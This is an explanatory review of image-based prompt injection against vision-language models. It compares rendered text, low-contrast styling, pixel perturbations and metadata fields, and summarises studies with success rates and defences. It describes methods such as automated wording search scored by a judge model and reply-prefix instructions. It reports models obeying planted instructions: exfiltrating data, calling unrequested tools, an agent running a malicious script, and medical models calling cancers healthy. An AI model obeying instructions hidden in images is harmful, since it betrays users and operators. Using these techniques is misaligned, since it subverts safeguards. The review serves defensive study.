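# Image-based prompt injection methods for vision-language models, compared by stealth, strength and difficulty

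## How an instruction in a picture reaches a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chat assistants that accept photographs are VLMs, and so are many of the models inside agents, which are programs that look at screenshots, send messages or call other software on a user's behalf. In an image-based prompt injection attack, someone places an instruction in an image, and the model carries it out, although it should treat the image only as material to look at. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a scanned invoice, and the model might forward the user's mail to a stranger because whoever prepared the invoice wrote that instruction on it.

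An attacker can put an instruction in several places in an image, and these differ a good deal in who can see the instruction and how reliably it works. Most of those differences come from the path the image takes into the model.

### From the file to the model's input

When a user uploads a photograph with a typed question, the image file contains a compressed picture. A decoder unpacks it into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The file can also hold text, such as the camera's model, a date, a location or a caption, much of it in a format called EXIF. Some applications copy this text into the model's input, while others pass on only the pixels.

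Resizing comes next. AI systems often scale down large images before the model receives them, as Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains, so the picture that reaches the model can differ from the one on the user's screen, and attackers can exploit the difference. Shrinking also decides which ordinary letters survive. If a screenshot 3,360 pixels wide becomes 336 pixels wide, a letter 40 pixels tall ends up 4 pixels tall. (Many newer models keep more pixels than this, or cut a large image into tiles and process each tile.)

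The vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns pixels into vectors, divides the picture into square patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide has 336 / 14 = 24 patches per side, or 24 × 24 = 576 in total. Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which the encoder converts into one vector. Its layers combine information across patches, so it can recognise a word that spans several of them. The resulting 576 vectors are embeddings, the form in which a model represents images or text. Encoders typically learn from very large collections of captioned images, many of which contain writing, and so pick up some ability to read.

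The last component, the projection, converts each of the 576 vectors to the length that the language model uses for its word pieces, or tokens. The simplest designs then put these vectors in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question. If the question has 20 tokens, the picture fills 576 of the 596 positions, about 97 per cent.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the same path as three functions. An encoder maps each kind of input to features, $Z_i = E_i(X_i)$. A fusion step combines them, $Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$, and a decoder produces the answer, $Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$. In the worked example, the fusion step concatenates the features, while other designs use attention between text and image. Either way, an attacker who cannot change the typed question may still control the image, which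 affects the output of all three functions.

### Why the model does not keep data and orders apart

By this point the language model is working from a single sequence that combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's input and the picture. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) writes this context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is data such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as content.

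Several vendors' documents, taken together, rank the sources of a model's instructions by authority. The model developer's hard rules come first, followed by the prompts of the platform and the operator, then the user's message. Web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files have no authority, and presumably neither do words inside an uploaded picture. This ranking describes how vendors want their models to behave. Training makes a model more likely to follow it, but nothing in the sequence of vectors enforces it.

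Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form became part of a database command. Programmers largely solved it with parametrised queries, which send the database a command with blanks in it and the visitor's values separately, so that no value can turn into a command. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and that guardrails only lower the likelihood that the model will treat data as an instruction.

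Damianakis and Psounis work in digital forensics, where an investigator may use a model to search a seized computer whose owner has planted text for it to find. In one demonstration, a planted note instructed the model to contact a web address before reporting its findings. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the note might be an attack, but the model made the request anyway. This was a single run of a small open model, and the bait was a text file, so the result can't be used to estimate success rates for images. It does suggest that better recognition of attacks would not be enough to stop them. They report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly, since late 2025, that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

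Some defences against prompt injection are harder to apply to pictures than to text. One of them, spotlighting, marks untrusted passages of text so that the model can tell them from the developer's instructions. According to Breitinger and colleagues, its inventors cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Spotlighting works on characters, and a picture provides no characters to mark until a program, or the model itself, has read the text in it.

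### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a prompt injection attack, content that the model should treat as data makes it follow the attacker's instruction. The attack is indirect when the content comes from a third party and the user is the victim, as with the invoice above. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and works against the operator's instructions.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content that it was trained to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override instructions that an operator or a user has given. Some attacks are both, but an attack with no such instructions to override is not an injection, however the attacker phrases it. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it involves no forbidden content.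 A harmful request to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

Much of the literature on images does not separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines prompt injection so that it includes inducing a jailbreak. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studies what it calls "typographic prompt injection", in which adversarial text appears as writing in an image. But 58% of its test material is jailbreak prompts, and the other 42% is the output of three methods that generate such prompts automatically. The typed message asks the model to follow the text in the image, so no third party is involved and the user has no separate task for the image to disrupt. The study can therefore show whether safety training holds when a harmful request arrives in an image, but not whether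 a model processing a user's invoice would abandon that task to follow an instruction in the image.

Mixing jailbreaks with indirect injections distorts comparisons in two ways. Stealth hardly matters in a jailbreak, because the attacker supplies the image and has no one to hide it from, except perhaps a filter. Success rates also measure different things, since a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, while an indirect injection has to override a legitimate request that the model is already processing. Jailbreaks are also the more common subject. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in full, 21 target safety training and 14 target control over the model's instructions, so a paper on malicious images may well report jailbreak results.

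### Four places for an instruction

In direct rendering, the attacker writes the instruction in the image as ordinary legible text, which passes through decoding, resizing and the encoder like any sign or caption. Visual styling takes the same path, but the attacker chooses the letters' colour, size, position or blending so that people overlook them while the model still reads them. The two methods differ in degree, because contrast and size vary continuously.

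Feature alignment uses no letters. The attacker changes pixels slightly, so that the encoder represents the image much as it would represent the attacker's instruction. Jain and colleagues give the general form of a targeted attack on a model $F$ with weights $\theta$:

$$\arg\min_{\delta} L(F(X + \delta; \theta), Y_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input $X$, $L$ measures the distance between the model's output and the output the attacker wants, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, which caps the size of the change. Feature alignment applies the same idea earlier in the model, comparing the encoder's output $E(X + \delta)$ with the embedding of a target. Even when the two are close, the rest of the model may not produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

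Metadata injection places the instruction in text fields inside the image file or attached to it. This text bypasses the vision encoder. It reaches the language model, as plain text, only if the application extracts the fields.

Breitinger and colleagues have published the scheme closest to this division, although they do not sort attacks into four classes. They describe each attack by its objective, technique, payload location and concealment method. For several pairs of location and concealment method, they also record which readers would notice the manipulation. Four of these pairs correspond to the four methods.

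| Method | Software that extracts text and metadata but cannot read images | Person who views the document normally | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rendering | unreachable | visible | visible to a vision model |
| Visual styling (low contrast) | unreachable | hidden | visible |
| Feature alignment (perturbation) | unreachable | hidden | hidden |
| Metadata injection (EXIF) | visible | hidden | visible if the application extracts the field |

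"Visible" means the reader notices the manipulation in routine work. "Hidden" means the reader processes the element but cannot judge it from that alone, and "unreachable" means the reader cannot examine it at all. A perturbation is therefore hidden from the model if the model processes it without detecting the manipulation. These entries are the researchers' judgements about one typical workflow, not measurements, and their three demonstrations all used plain text files.

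Breitinger and colleagues' scheme differs from the four methods in how it treats perturbations. It classes them as modification, the planting of false content, because Breitinger and colleagues have in mind pixel changes that make a model misclassify a picture. Feature alignment aims to make an image work as a command. The scheme classifies attacks by their effect on the model, so a perturbation that achieved this would count as injection, while one that only changed the model's description of the picture would not. How often perturbed images do more than change the description is one of the main uncertainties about feature alignment.

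### How published surveys divide the field

Most surveys sort attacks by something other than location. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 studies and sorts them by attack vector (direct, indirect or multimodal), by objective and by how attackers produce the payload. Sorting by vector is useful for listing the ways into a system, but it is coarse for images. The multimodal class includes both legible instructions in medical scans and EnvInjection, an attack that perturbs the pixels of web pages, and few defences would stop both. The classes also overlap, since a picture from a third party is an indirect vector as well, and the survey lists EnvInjection as both indirect and multimodal.

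Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal into four families, which target the correctness of answers, safety training, control over the model's instructions, and the training process. This arrangement is the most helpful for an organisation that wants to know what it stands to lose, and it is also the one that keeps injections and jailbreaks in separate families. They reject sorting by modality, arguing that it scatters related attacks. Their own arrangement does not distinguish attacks by method, so a caption and a perturbation that trigger the same unwanted tool call would fall in the same family.

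*A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* classifies injections by modality, separating those that use one kind of input from those that coordinate image and text. A defender can use this division to see how many inputs the attacker has to control. That number constrains indirect injection, because a third party who supplies a picture usually doesn't control the user's typed question. But the survey classifies both perturbations and rendered text as unimodal, so the division does little to distinguish image methods from each other.

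PIAtlas, the taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, moves furthest from classifying attacks by location. It considers only how the injected text works on the model, for instance by imitating a trusted source, supplying a reason to comply or prescribing the form of the answer. It therefore classifies an instruction in a picture by its wording and treats the picture only as a means of delivery. It does not cover perturbations with no readable instruction. People who write test suites can use PIAtlas to check whether their attacks vary in kind or only in vocabulary, and Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only part of the range. The taxonomy also shows how comparisons between image methods can mislead. If one experiment renders a crude instruction as visible text and another hides a cleverly worded one, the difference in success may come from the wording.

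Sorting attacks by the instruction's location helps match them to defences. Software that reads text in images can find legible letters and perhaps disguised ones. Removing metadata clears the file fields but leaves the pixels unchanged. Neither measure addresses a perturbation, which contains no text. Sorting by goal remains more useful for understanding the attacker's purpose or the damage, since location indicates neither.

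### Stealth, strength and difficulty

Words like "stealthy" and "powerful" mean different things in different papers, so comparing the four methods requires criteria that others can check.

Stealth depends on whether a person viewing the image in ordinary use would notice the instruction or sense that something is off. It also depends on whether a scanner, meaning software that automatically inspects the file before the model receives it, would flag it. The two can differ. Nearly everyone who looks at the picture will miss an instruction in the file's caption field, but a program that lists metadata shows it immediately. The scanner has to be described too, because using one that reads text in images changes the first row of the table above and probably the second. Breitinger and colleagues argue that a concealment method is hidden or visible only relative to a reader and that reader's tools.

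Researchers often use a perturbation's budget as a proxy for its stealth. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the budget limits how far any single pixel value may move, while under $L_0$ it limits how many values may change. Neither is evidence about what people notice, which has to be tested by showing them the images.

Strength is the rate at which an attack achieves the attacker's exact goal while the user's own task is present. Geng and colleagues, who follow an earlier framework, count an attack as successful when the output reaches 70% similarity to the injected task's target. That may be reasonable for free text, but a message sent to the wrong address can closely resemble the intended one and still be useless to the attacker. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which tests legible instructions in images, is stricter and counts whether the model made a specific tool call. An ordinary program can also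 check whether an exact goal was met. Breitinger and colleagues note that AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, checks the state of the environment because a language model acting as judge is open to the same manipulation as the agent.

By this standard, drift is a failure. If a perturbed photograph of a dog makes the model describe a cat, or give a vague or confused answer, the image has changed the output without delivering the instruction. Such an attack may still do harm by sabotaging the model's answer. The second condition excludes experiments like the one in *Reading Between the Pixels*, where the typed message tells the model to obey the image. In a real injection, the instruction in the image would have to compete with the typed message.

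Difficulty covers access, computation and skill. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. Of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed. Typing text into an image editor takes almost no computation, while some other attacks need long optimisation on specialised hardware. Skill is the hardest of the three to observe. Geng and colleagues mention a framework by Kumar and others that uses required expertise as one of its axes, but the expertise required changes when someone publishes a tool, so it is more sensible to ask what an attacker would have to build that is not already available.

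The labels "white-box" and "black-box" need some care when applied to feature alignment. Breitinger and colleagues write that perturbations require white-box knowledge, which a typical suspect lacks. Jain and colleagues describe 2023 work by Dong and others, who optimised images on open vision encoders and found that they also caused wrong descriptions in Google's closed Bard assistant. Bard misdescribed the images rather than obeying injected instructions, so the result does not settle how well injections transfer, but it does show that an attacker without the target's weights can prepare an image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. Such an attack is black-box when used, but somebody still had to run the optimisation on weights they possessed, and a fair rating of difficulty includes that work.

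## Direct rendering tested on commercial models of 2026

Direct rendering needs only an image containing text, and people tried it within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-4's image input to its users in September 2023. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collects several demonstrations. Meet Patel asked the model to describe a white image whose black text told it to stop describing the image and greet the user, and the model replied with a greeting. Johann Rehberger wrote instructions into the speech bubbles of a cartoon robot, and the model followed them by putting a summary of the conversation into a web address. Because the chat interface loaded images from outside servers, the summary was recorded in the logs of a server that Rehberger controlled. People shared these examples because they worked, so they show that the attack was possible but not how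 often it succeeded.

### The oncology study

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) measured the success rates of prompt injection on medical images. The study used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and photographs of skin. The model received each image with a request to describe it and a template for the answer. The injected instruction told the model to name the organ and report it as healthy. It was given as typed text, as text in the image, or as text in another image sent just before. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. The study covers 594 attacks on four models, all from the first half of 2024.

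| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is the difference between the two miss rates (for Claude 3 Opus, subtraction gives 35%, slightly more than the reported figure). Subtracting is reasonable because it excludes lesions that the model would miss without an attack. But the rates combine typed text with both kinds of text shown in images, so they don't measure direct rendering alone. The sample of 18 images is also small.

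Clusmann and colleagues also tried tiny letters and dark grey letters on black. Both worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. The grey letters worked much less well on the Claude models, where the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reminding the model of its ethical duties helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack success rate dropped from 64.8% to 27.8%.

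Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) overlaid text on 100 clips of surgical video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a later study with two of the same researchers. With the text on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.22 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 0.80 to 0.50 for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, though newer than the 2024 models, still fell from 0.65 to 0.24. In the tests on bleeding, at least, the overlay was a false finding and not a command, so part of the loss may come from models believing a caption, which is a different failure from obeying one.

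### What *Repeat-After-Me* counted as success

*Repeat-After-Me*, from September 2026, tests whether an injected image can make Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro call a function, such as one that pays a bill or deletes a repository. Such a call does damage directly, whereas a wrong description does harm only if someone relies on it. The attack is also harder, because the model has to produce the exact function name and arguments while processing a different request from the user.

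In its threat model, the attacker controls only one image and cannot reach the system prompt, the list of tools, the chat history or the user's question. The attacker has only black-box access to the model. The user's request is always real. The researchers took 100 scanned documents, each with a question about its content, from DocVQA, a public collection.

The attacker tried either to steal private data or to make the model call a tool. In the data theft tests, the system prompt contained details about an invented person, such as health conditions or financial events, and an instruction not to disclose them. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the detail the attacker wanted. In the tool call tests, the system prompt contained a description of a tool and an instruction to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called the right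 tool with the right arguments in its native format, the structured output that other software executes. Announcing the call or writing it as Python code did not count. An ordinary program checked the final results.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, full attack | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Tool call, full attack | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tool call, fixed text describing the attacker's wish | 0% | 9% | 18% |
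| Tool call, fixed text supplying the reply | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| Tool call, wording drawn from earlier successes | 6% | 6% | 75% |
| Median search steps per successful tool call | 17 | 12 | 1 |

### Why adapting beat fixed text

The fixed text in the third row describes in plain language what the attacker wants done. To carry it out, the model has to read the text, treat it as an instruction, prioritize it over the user's request and then work out the correct tool call. In the next row, the image instead contains the opening of a reply and an instruction to start with it. A language model writes each token as a continuation of the ones before, so once it has written the opening, it tends to write the rest. The model can also go on to answer the user's question, which reduces the conflict between the two instructions. Across six models, three commercial and three with open weights, this change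 alone raised average success at tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7%. It barely raised success against Claude and slightly lowered it against GPT-5.5.

The method that worked on those two models was an automated search for effective wording. A second language model proposes new wordings, a program draws each onto the image, and the target model replies. A third model, the judge, scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the best wording becomes the starting point for the next step. The scores help the search build on partial successes, since a call to the right tool with one wrong argument is much closer to the goal than no call at all. Attacks that use fixed text lack this feedback, and repeating the same phrasing achieves little if the model has learned to disregard it.

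The researchers tried 32 wordings per step for at most 50 steps, or 1,600 tries. Among successful searches, the median was 17 steps for Claude, or about 540 tries, and 12 steps for GPT-5.5, or about 380 tries. For Gemini, half of the successes came in the first step. On Claude and GPT-5.5, more than half of the 100 searches reached the 50-step limit without producing the call.

The 47% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 1,600 tries worked, not the chance that a given image works when a victim opens it. Some of the gain over fixed text may come from the number of tries rather than the judge's guidance, because the comparison does not separate the two.

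The attacker in these runs could also refine the wording against the user's actual question, which a third party who plants an image usually can't do. When the researchers moved the finished wording to a different document with a different question, the success rate for tool calls fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini. When they prepared the images on Claude and tried them on the other two models, the success rate was 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker who had to guess both the question and the model would presumably do worse still, though no test combined the two.

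### How much of the older evidence still holds

Fixed text of the kind used in 2023 failed against Claude Opus 4.7 and never extracted private data from any of the three commercial models. Success rates from 2023 and 2024, including the oncology study's 67% for GPT-4o, are out of date as estimates for such models. The older and newer results are not directly comparable, however, because a greeting or a false "healthy" is much easier to obtain than a tool call with exact arguments.

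For easy goals, simple text still worked on several models from 2025. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed short instructions on paper, placed them in rooms and photographed them through smart glasses. They chose the wording beforehand using digital images and did not adapt it to each photograph. Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its description of the scene in every trial. Claude Sonnet 4 reported a staircase as safe in 62% of trials but never gave a wrong direction to the exit. Gemini 3 Flash gave a wrong direction in 54% of trials. Most of these rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photographs per test, so one photograph moves a rate by about four points.

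### Position, size and contrast

The main experiments in *Repeat-After-Me* put the instruction in one full-width line at the top of the page, at the strongest contrast tested. The researchers then changed one property at a time. On the study's own contrast scale, 0 is a black background behind the text and 238 is one that nearly matches the page.

| Layout of the text (tool-call success) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
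|---|---|---|---|
| Top, full line, contrast 0 | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Letters of 8 pixels | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Letters of 16 pixels | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| Letters of 24 pixels | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Contrast 128 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Contrast 178 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| Contrast 238 | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The attack works well on Claude and GPT-5.5 only when the text is easy to see. With 8-pixel text, success drops to 7% on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5, and at the faintest contrast it drops from 47% to 0% on both. A person who opens the document would have a fair chance of noticing the version that works, although nobody tested this with people. On Gemini, position matters, but size has no clear trend, and text that nearly matches its background still succeeds 77% of the time. Experiments with camouflaged text examine that weakness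 more closely.

It is less clear why success falls when the letters are small or faint. The model may fail to read them, or it may read them and give them less weight. Models can usually read ordinary overlaid text. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), most models detected over 80% of the instructions placed on images. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that every model it tested could recognise the text in a picture of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed it. Neither result covers 8-pixel letters, which may become illegible when the image is resized before it reaches the encoder. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with printed signs. Moving the camera from 1 metre to 2.5 metres cut success from 67% to 29% on the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero on GPT-4o. Dim light and an oblique angle made less difference.

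In describing the layout tests, the researchers also do not say whether they reran the search for each layout. If they reused wording that had succeeded at the top of the page, an attacker who optimised the wording for small or faint text might do better than the results in the table.

### A test on a working agent

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people can connect to chat channels such as Discord. Its prompts warn the model not to follow instructions in outside content. *Repeat-After-Me* simulated an untrusted channel member trying to make the assistant overwrite one of its own configuration files. The assistant loads those files into its system prompt at every launch, so a successful change would persist and carry the operator's authority.

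This attacker could send typed messages as well as an image. After a long search, typed text alone succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini. Adding an optimised image raised the rates to 90% and 100%. No condition used an image alone, so these figures don't show how strong direct rendering is by itself, or whether models obey typed text more readily than pictured text. In a test on a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one image and one message got the agent to download and run a malicious script.

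In all the commercial tests, the image was part of the user's message. The tests did not cover images returned by a tool, which is how agents often receive them, for instance when they open a web page. The researchers expect their attack to be weaker in that case because vendors train models to give tool output less authority.

### Tools

Adding fixed text to a picture takes almost no skill and can be done with an image editor, such as GIMP or Photoshop, or a drawing library, such as Pillow for Python. The adaptive attack needs paid access to the target model, two other language models and a program to connect them. PAIR, TAP and OPRO are published methods for this kind of search, and *Repeat-After-Me* follows PAIR. The attack needs no specialised hardware, but it can take up to 1,600 queries per image, at a cost the researchers call substantial.

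### Reading the text out and screening it

The matching defence uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. A second program then checks the text for instructions, and the application can block the image, hide the suspicious part or warn the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a version already in use, which ran images through an OCR tool and computed moderation scores for the extracted text. The scores measure disallowed content, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and an injected instruction to pay a bill contains none.

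*Repeat-After-Me* tried OCR and several other defences against the images it had already optimised for tool calls.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| System prompt: text in images is data | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| System prompt: no tool calls the user did not request | 8% | 46% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 24% | 21% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 25% | 4% | 57% |
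| OCR text with injections removed | 19% | 38% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning to the model | 3% | 32% | 16% |
| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 6% | 21% | 5% |

Removing the injections from the extracted text helped less than one might expect, probably because the model received the cleaned text together with the original image, where the instruction was still legible. Marking the full text as untrusted worked better on all three models, perhaps because it identified the words to distrust.

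Screening seems to work better when it alters the image. Li and colleagues built a filter that finds text with OCR, has a language model score how much each piece resembles a malicious instruction, and blurs high-scoring text before the target model sees the image. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash for the abandoned descriptions, and from 100% to 15% on Qwen3-VL-235B for the unsafe staircases. Li and colleagues call the filter a prototype and say it has a limited effect on ordinary use, but excessive blurring could remove signs that a wearer needs.

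The results are worse on web pages. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran OCR on screenshots and passed the text to five existing prompt injection detectors. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 29% of attacks on average. That average slightly understates how well text screening works, because the eight attack types include pixel perturbations, which contain no text. PromptArmor caught 76% and 78% of attacks in two types that write instructions into pop-ups, messages or emails. But it caught none of another set of pop-up attacks, which presumably also contained readable text.

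Du and colleagues' own detector, SnapGuard, reads each screenshot twice, once with near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text, and looks for phrases that prompt an action. It also measures how smooth the image is. It caught 66% of attacks with the inverted reading and 57% without it, so plain OCR does miss some low-contrast text. It also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. If such errors were independent, an agent that looked at ten harmless screens would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms are hard to avoid because legitimate pages are full of phrases like "click here". Speed depends on the OCR program. DeepSeek-OCR took about 79 seconds per screenshot, while SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds in total with the lighter Tesseract.

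*Repeat-After-Me* and *Devil in the Lens* tested OCR defences only against attackers who could not adapt to them. On Claude and GPT-5.5, adapting the attack to the model raised tool-call success from 6% to 47%, and an attacker who could query the defended system might also find wording that gets past the screener.

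## Whether models obey text in a picture less than typed text

An attacker who can get a model to read a document can often include the instruction as either typed text or a picture of text. There are good reasons to expect either one to work better.

Pictures might work better than typed text because many applications screen incoming text with software that cannot read images. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from typed examples, so the same request in a picture may not trigger a refusal. *Reading Between the Pixels* cites two older results consistent with this. FigStep, a method that draws harmful requests as images, succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models, and in tests with the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, images of text could raise attack success from 5% to 77%.

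Typed text might also work better because models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed examples, whereas pictures mostly appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. A model could then read a command in a picture correctly but treat it as more content to describe. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests this as one reason plain instructions in images often fail.

### Jailbreak prompts, typed and drawn

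*Reading Between the Pixels*, by three researchers at Cisco, tested four models on 1,000 harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection. Each model received every prompt as typed text and as images of black letters on a white square, in twelve font sizes. A judge built on GPT-4o counted an attack as successful if the reply contained anything that would help with the harmful request, even alongside warnings.

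| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 20-pixel letters | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 6-pixel letters | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-4o and Claude complied far less often when the prompt was a picture. Mistral's rate fell by 11 points, while Qwen's hardly changed. These figures are somewhat noisy. In a second set of results for 20-pixel letters, used as the baseline for a later experiment, Qwen's rate was 43.4%, which is 5.5 points below its rate for typed text, compared with 0.7 points below in the first set.

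Because these are jailbreaks, the results mainly reflect the models' safety training. The researchers also switched off the guardrails around the three commercial models, so the experiment can't show whether pictures get past separate text filters, which is half of the argument for using pictures.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. An automated method called GCG produced 23% of them by adding a string of seemingly random characters that an optimiser had found to weaken refusals. On GPT-4o, the GCG prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images, which accounts for more than half of that model's overall drop. The strings probably depend on the exact tokens that typed characters produce, which a picture does not reproduce. Success also fell for the prompts that the study labels simply as jailbreaks, from 10.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% on Claude.

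*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) reports the opposite result. Drawing harmful requests as images raised attack success by an average of 6.99 percentage points in its tests, while the average over Cisco's four models fell by about 17.5 points at 20 pixels. Whether pictures weaken or strengthen refusals of jailbreaks seems to depend on the models and prompts.

### What embedding distance measures

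The Cisco researchers also looked for a cheap way to predict when a picture of text would work. A multimodal embedding model maps texts and images to vectors in one shared space, so software can compare a sentence with a picture of it. If $t$ is the embedding of a prompt $p$ and $v$ is the embedding of its image $I$, both scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

$$d(p, I) = \|v - t\|_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

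where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. A distance of 0 means that they point the same way, and a distance of about 1.41 means that they are at right angles. With JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models in the study, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel letters to 1.090 for 28-pixel letters.

Attack success tended to rise as the distance fell. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the target and the embedding model. For JinaCLIP, correlations were similar when the images were rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded, ranging from −0.72 to −0.89. In a summary on Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues propose using the distance as a quick way to flag risky images.

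These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only ten or twelve averages and much of the pattern comes from letters too small to read reliably. On Claude, success peaked at 21.6% with 10-pixel letters and was 18.0% with 28-pixel letters, even though JinaCLIP's distance kept falling between those sizes. The distance also doesn't predict which types of prompt work best. Prompts from GPTFuzz, another automated method, had the smallest average distance, 1.07, but never worked as images on GPT-4o. Prompts from a third method, TAP, had an average distance of 1.12 and worked 38.4% of the time.

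The distance seems to measure mainly whether a model can read the text. A follow-up to *Reading Between the Pixels* likewise attributes the correlation to two factors, legibility and refusal. The distance would also be hard to use in a detector, because the study measured it from each image to that image's source text, which a defender doesn't have until a program has read the image. Comparing images with a library of known injections might avoid this problem, but the test set contained only attacks, so it can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate.

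### Drawing untrusted text as a defence

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, studied prompt injection, not jailbreaks, and tested a defence called Pictionary. The application converts all untrusted text, such as an uploaded document or a tool's output, into an image before the model receives it. The system prompt and the user's request stay typed. If an attacker writes a command into an email, the model receives that command as a picture.

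The researchers first gave six models two harmless instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing about a cat and writing about a dog, with one typed and the other in a picture. The models followed either kind almost every time when it appeared alone. When both appeared together, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed instruction about twice as often as the pictured one, and Kimi-K2.6 followed the typed one about 300 times as often.

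They then tested seven fixed attack wordings on ten models, using two benchmarks, DirectInject and AgentDojo. DirectInject combines four document tasks with 14 unwanted tool calls, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's chosen function, even with the wrong arguments. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles things like bank accounts and travel bookings. An attack there counted as successful if at least one of the seven wordings achieved the attacker's exact goal.

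| Model | DirectInject, text → image | AgentDojo, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% |
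| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% |
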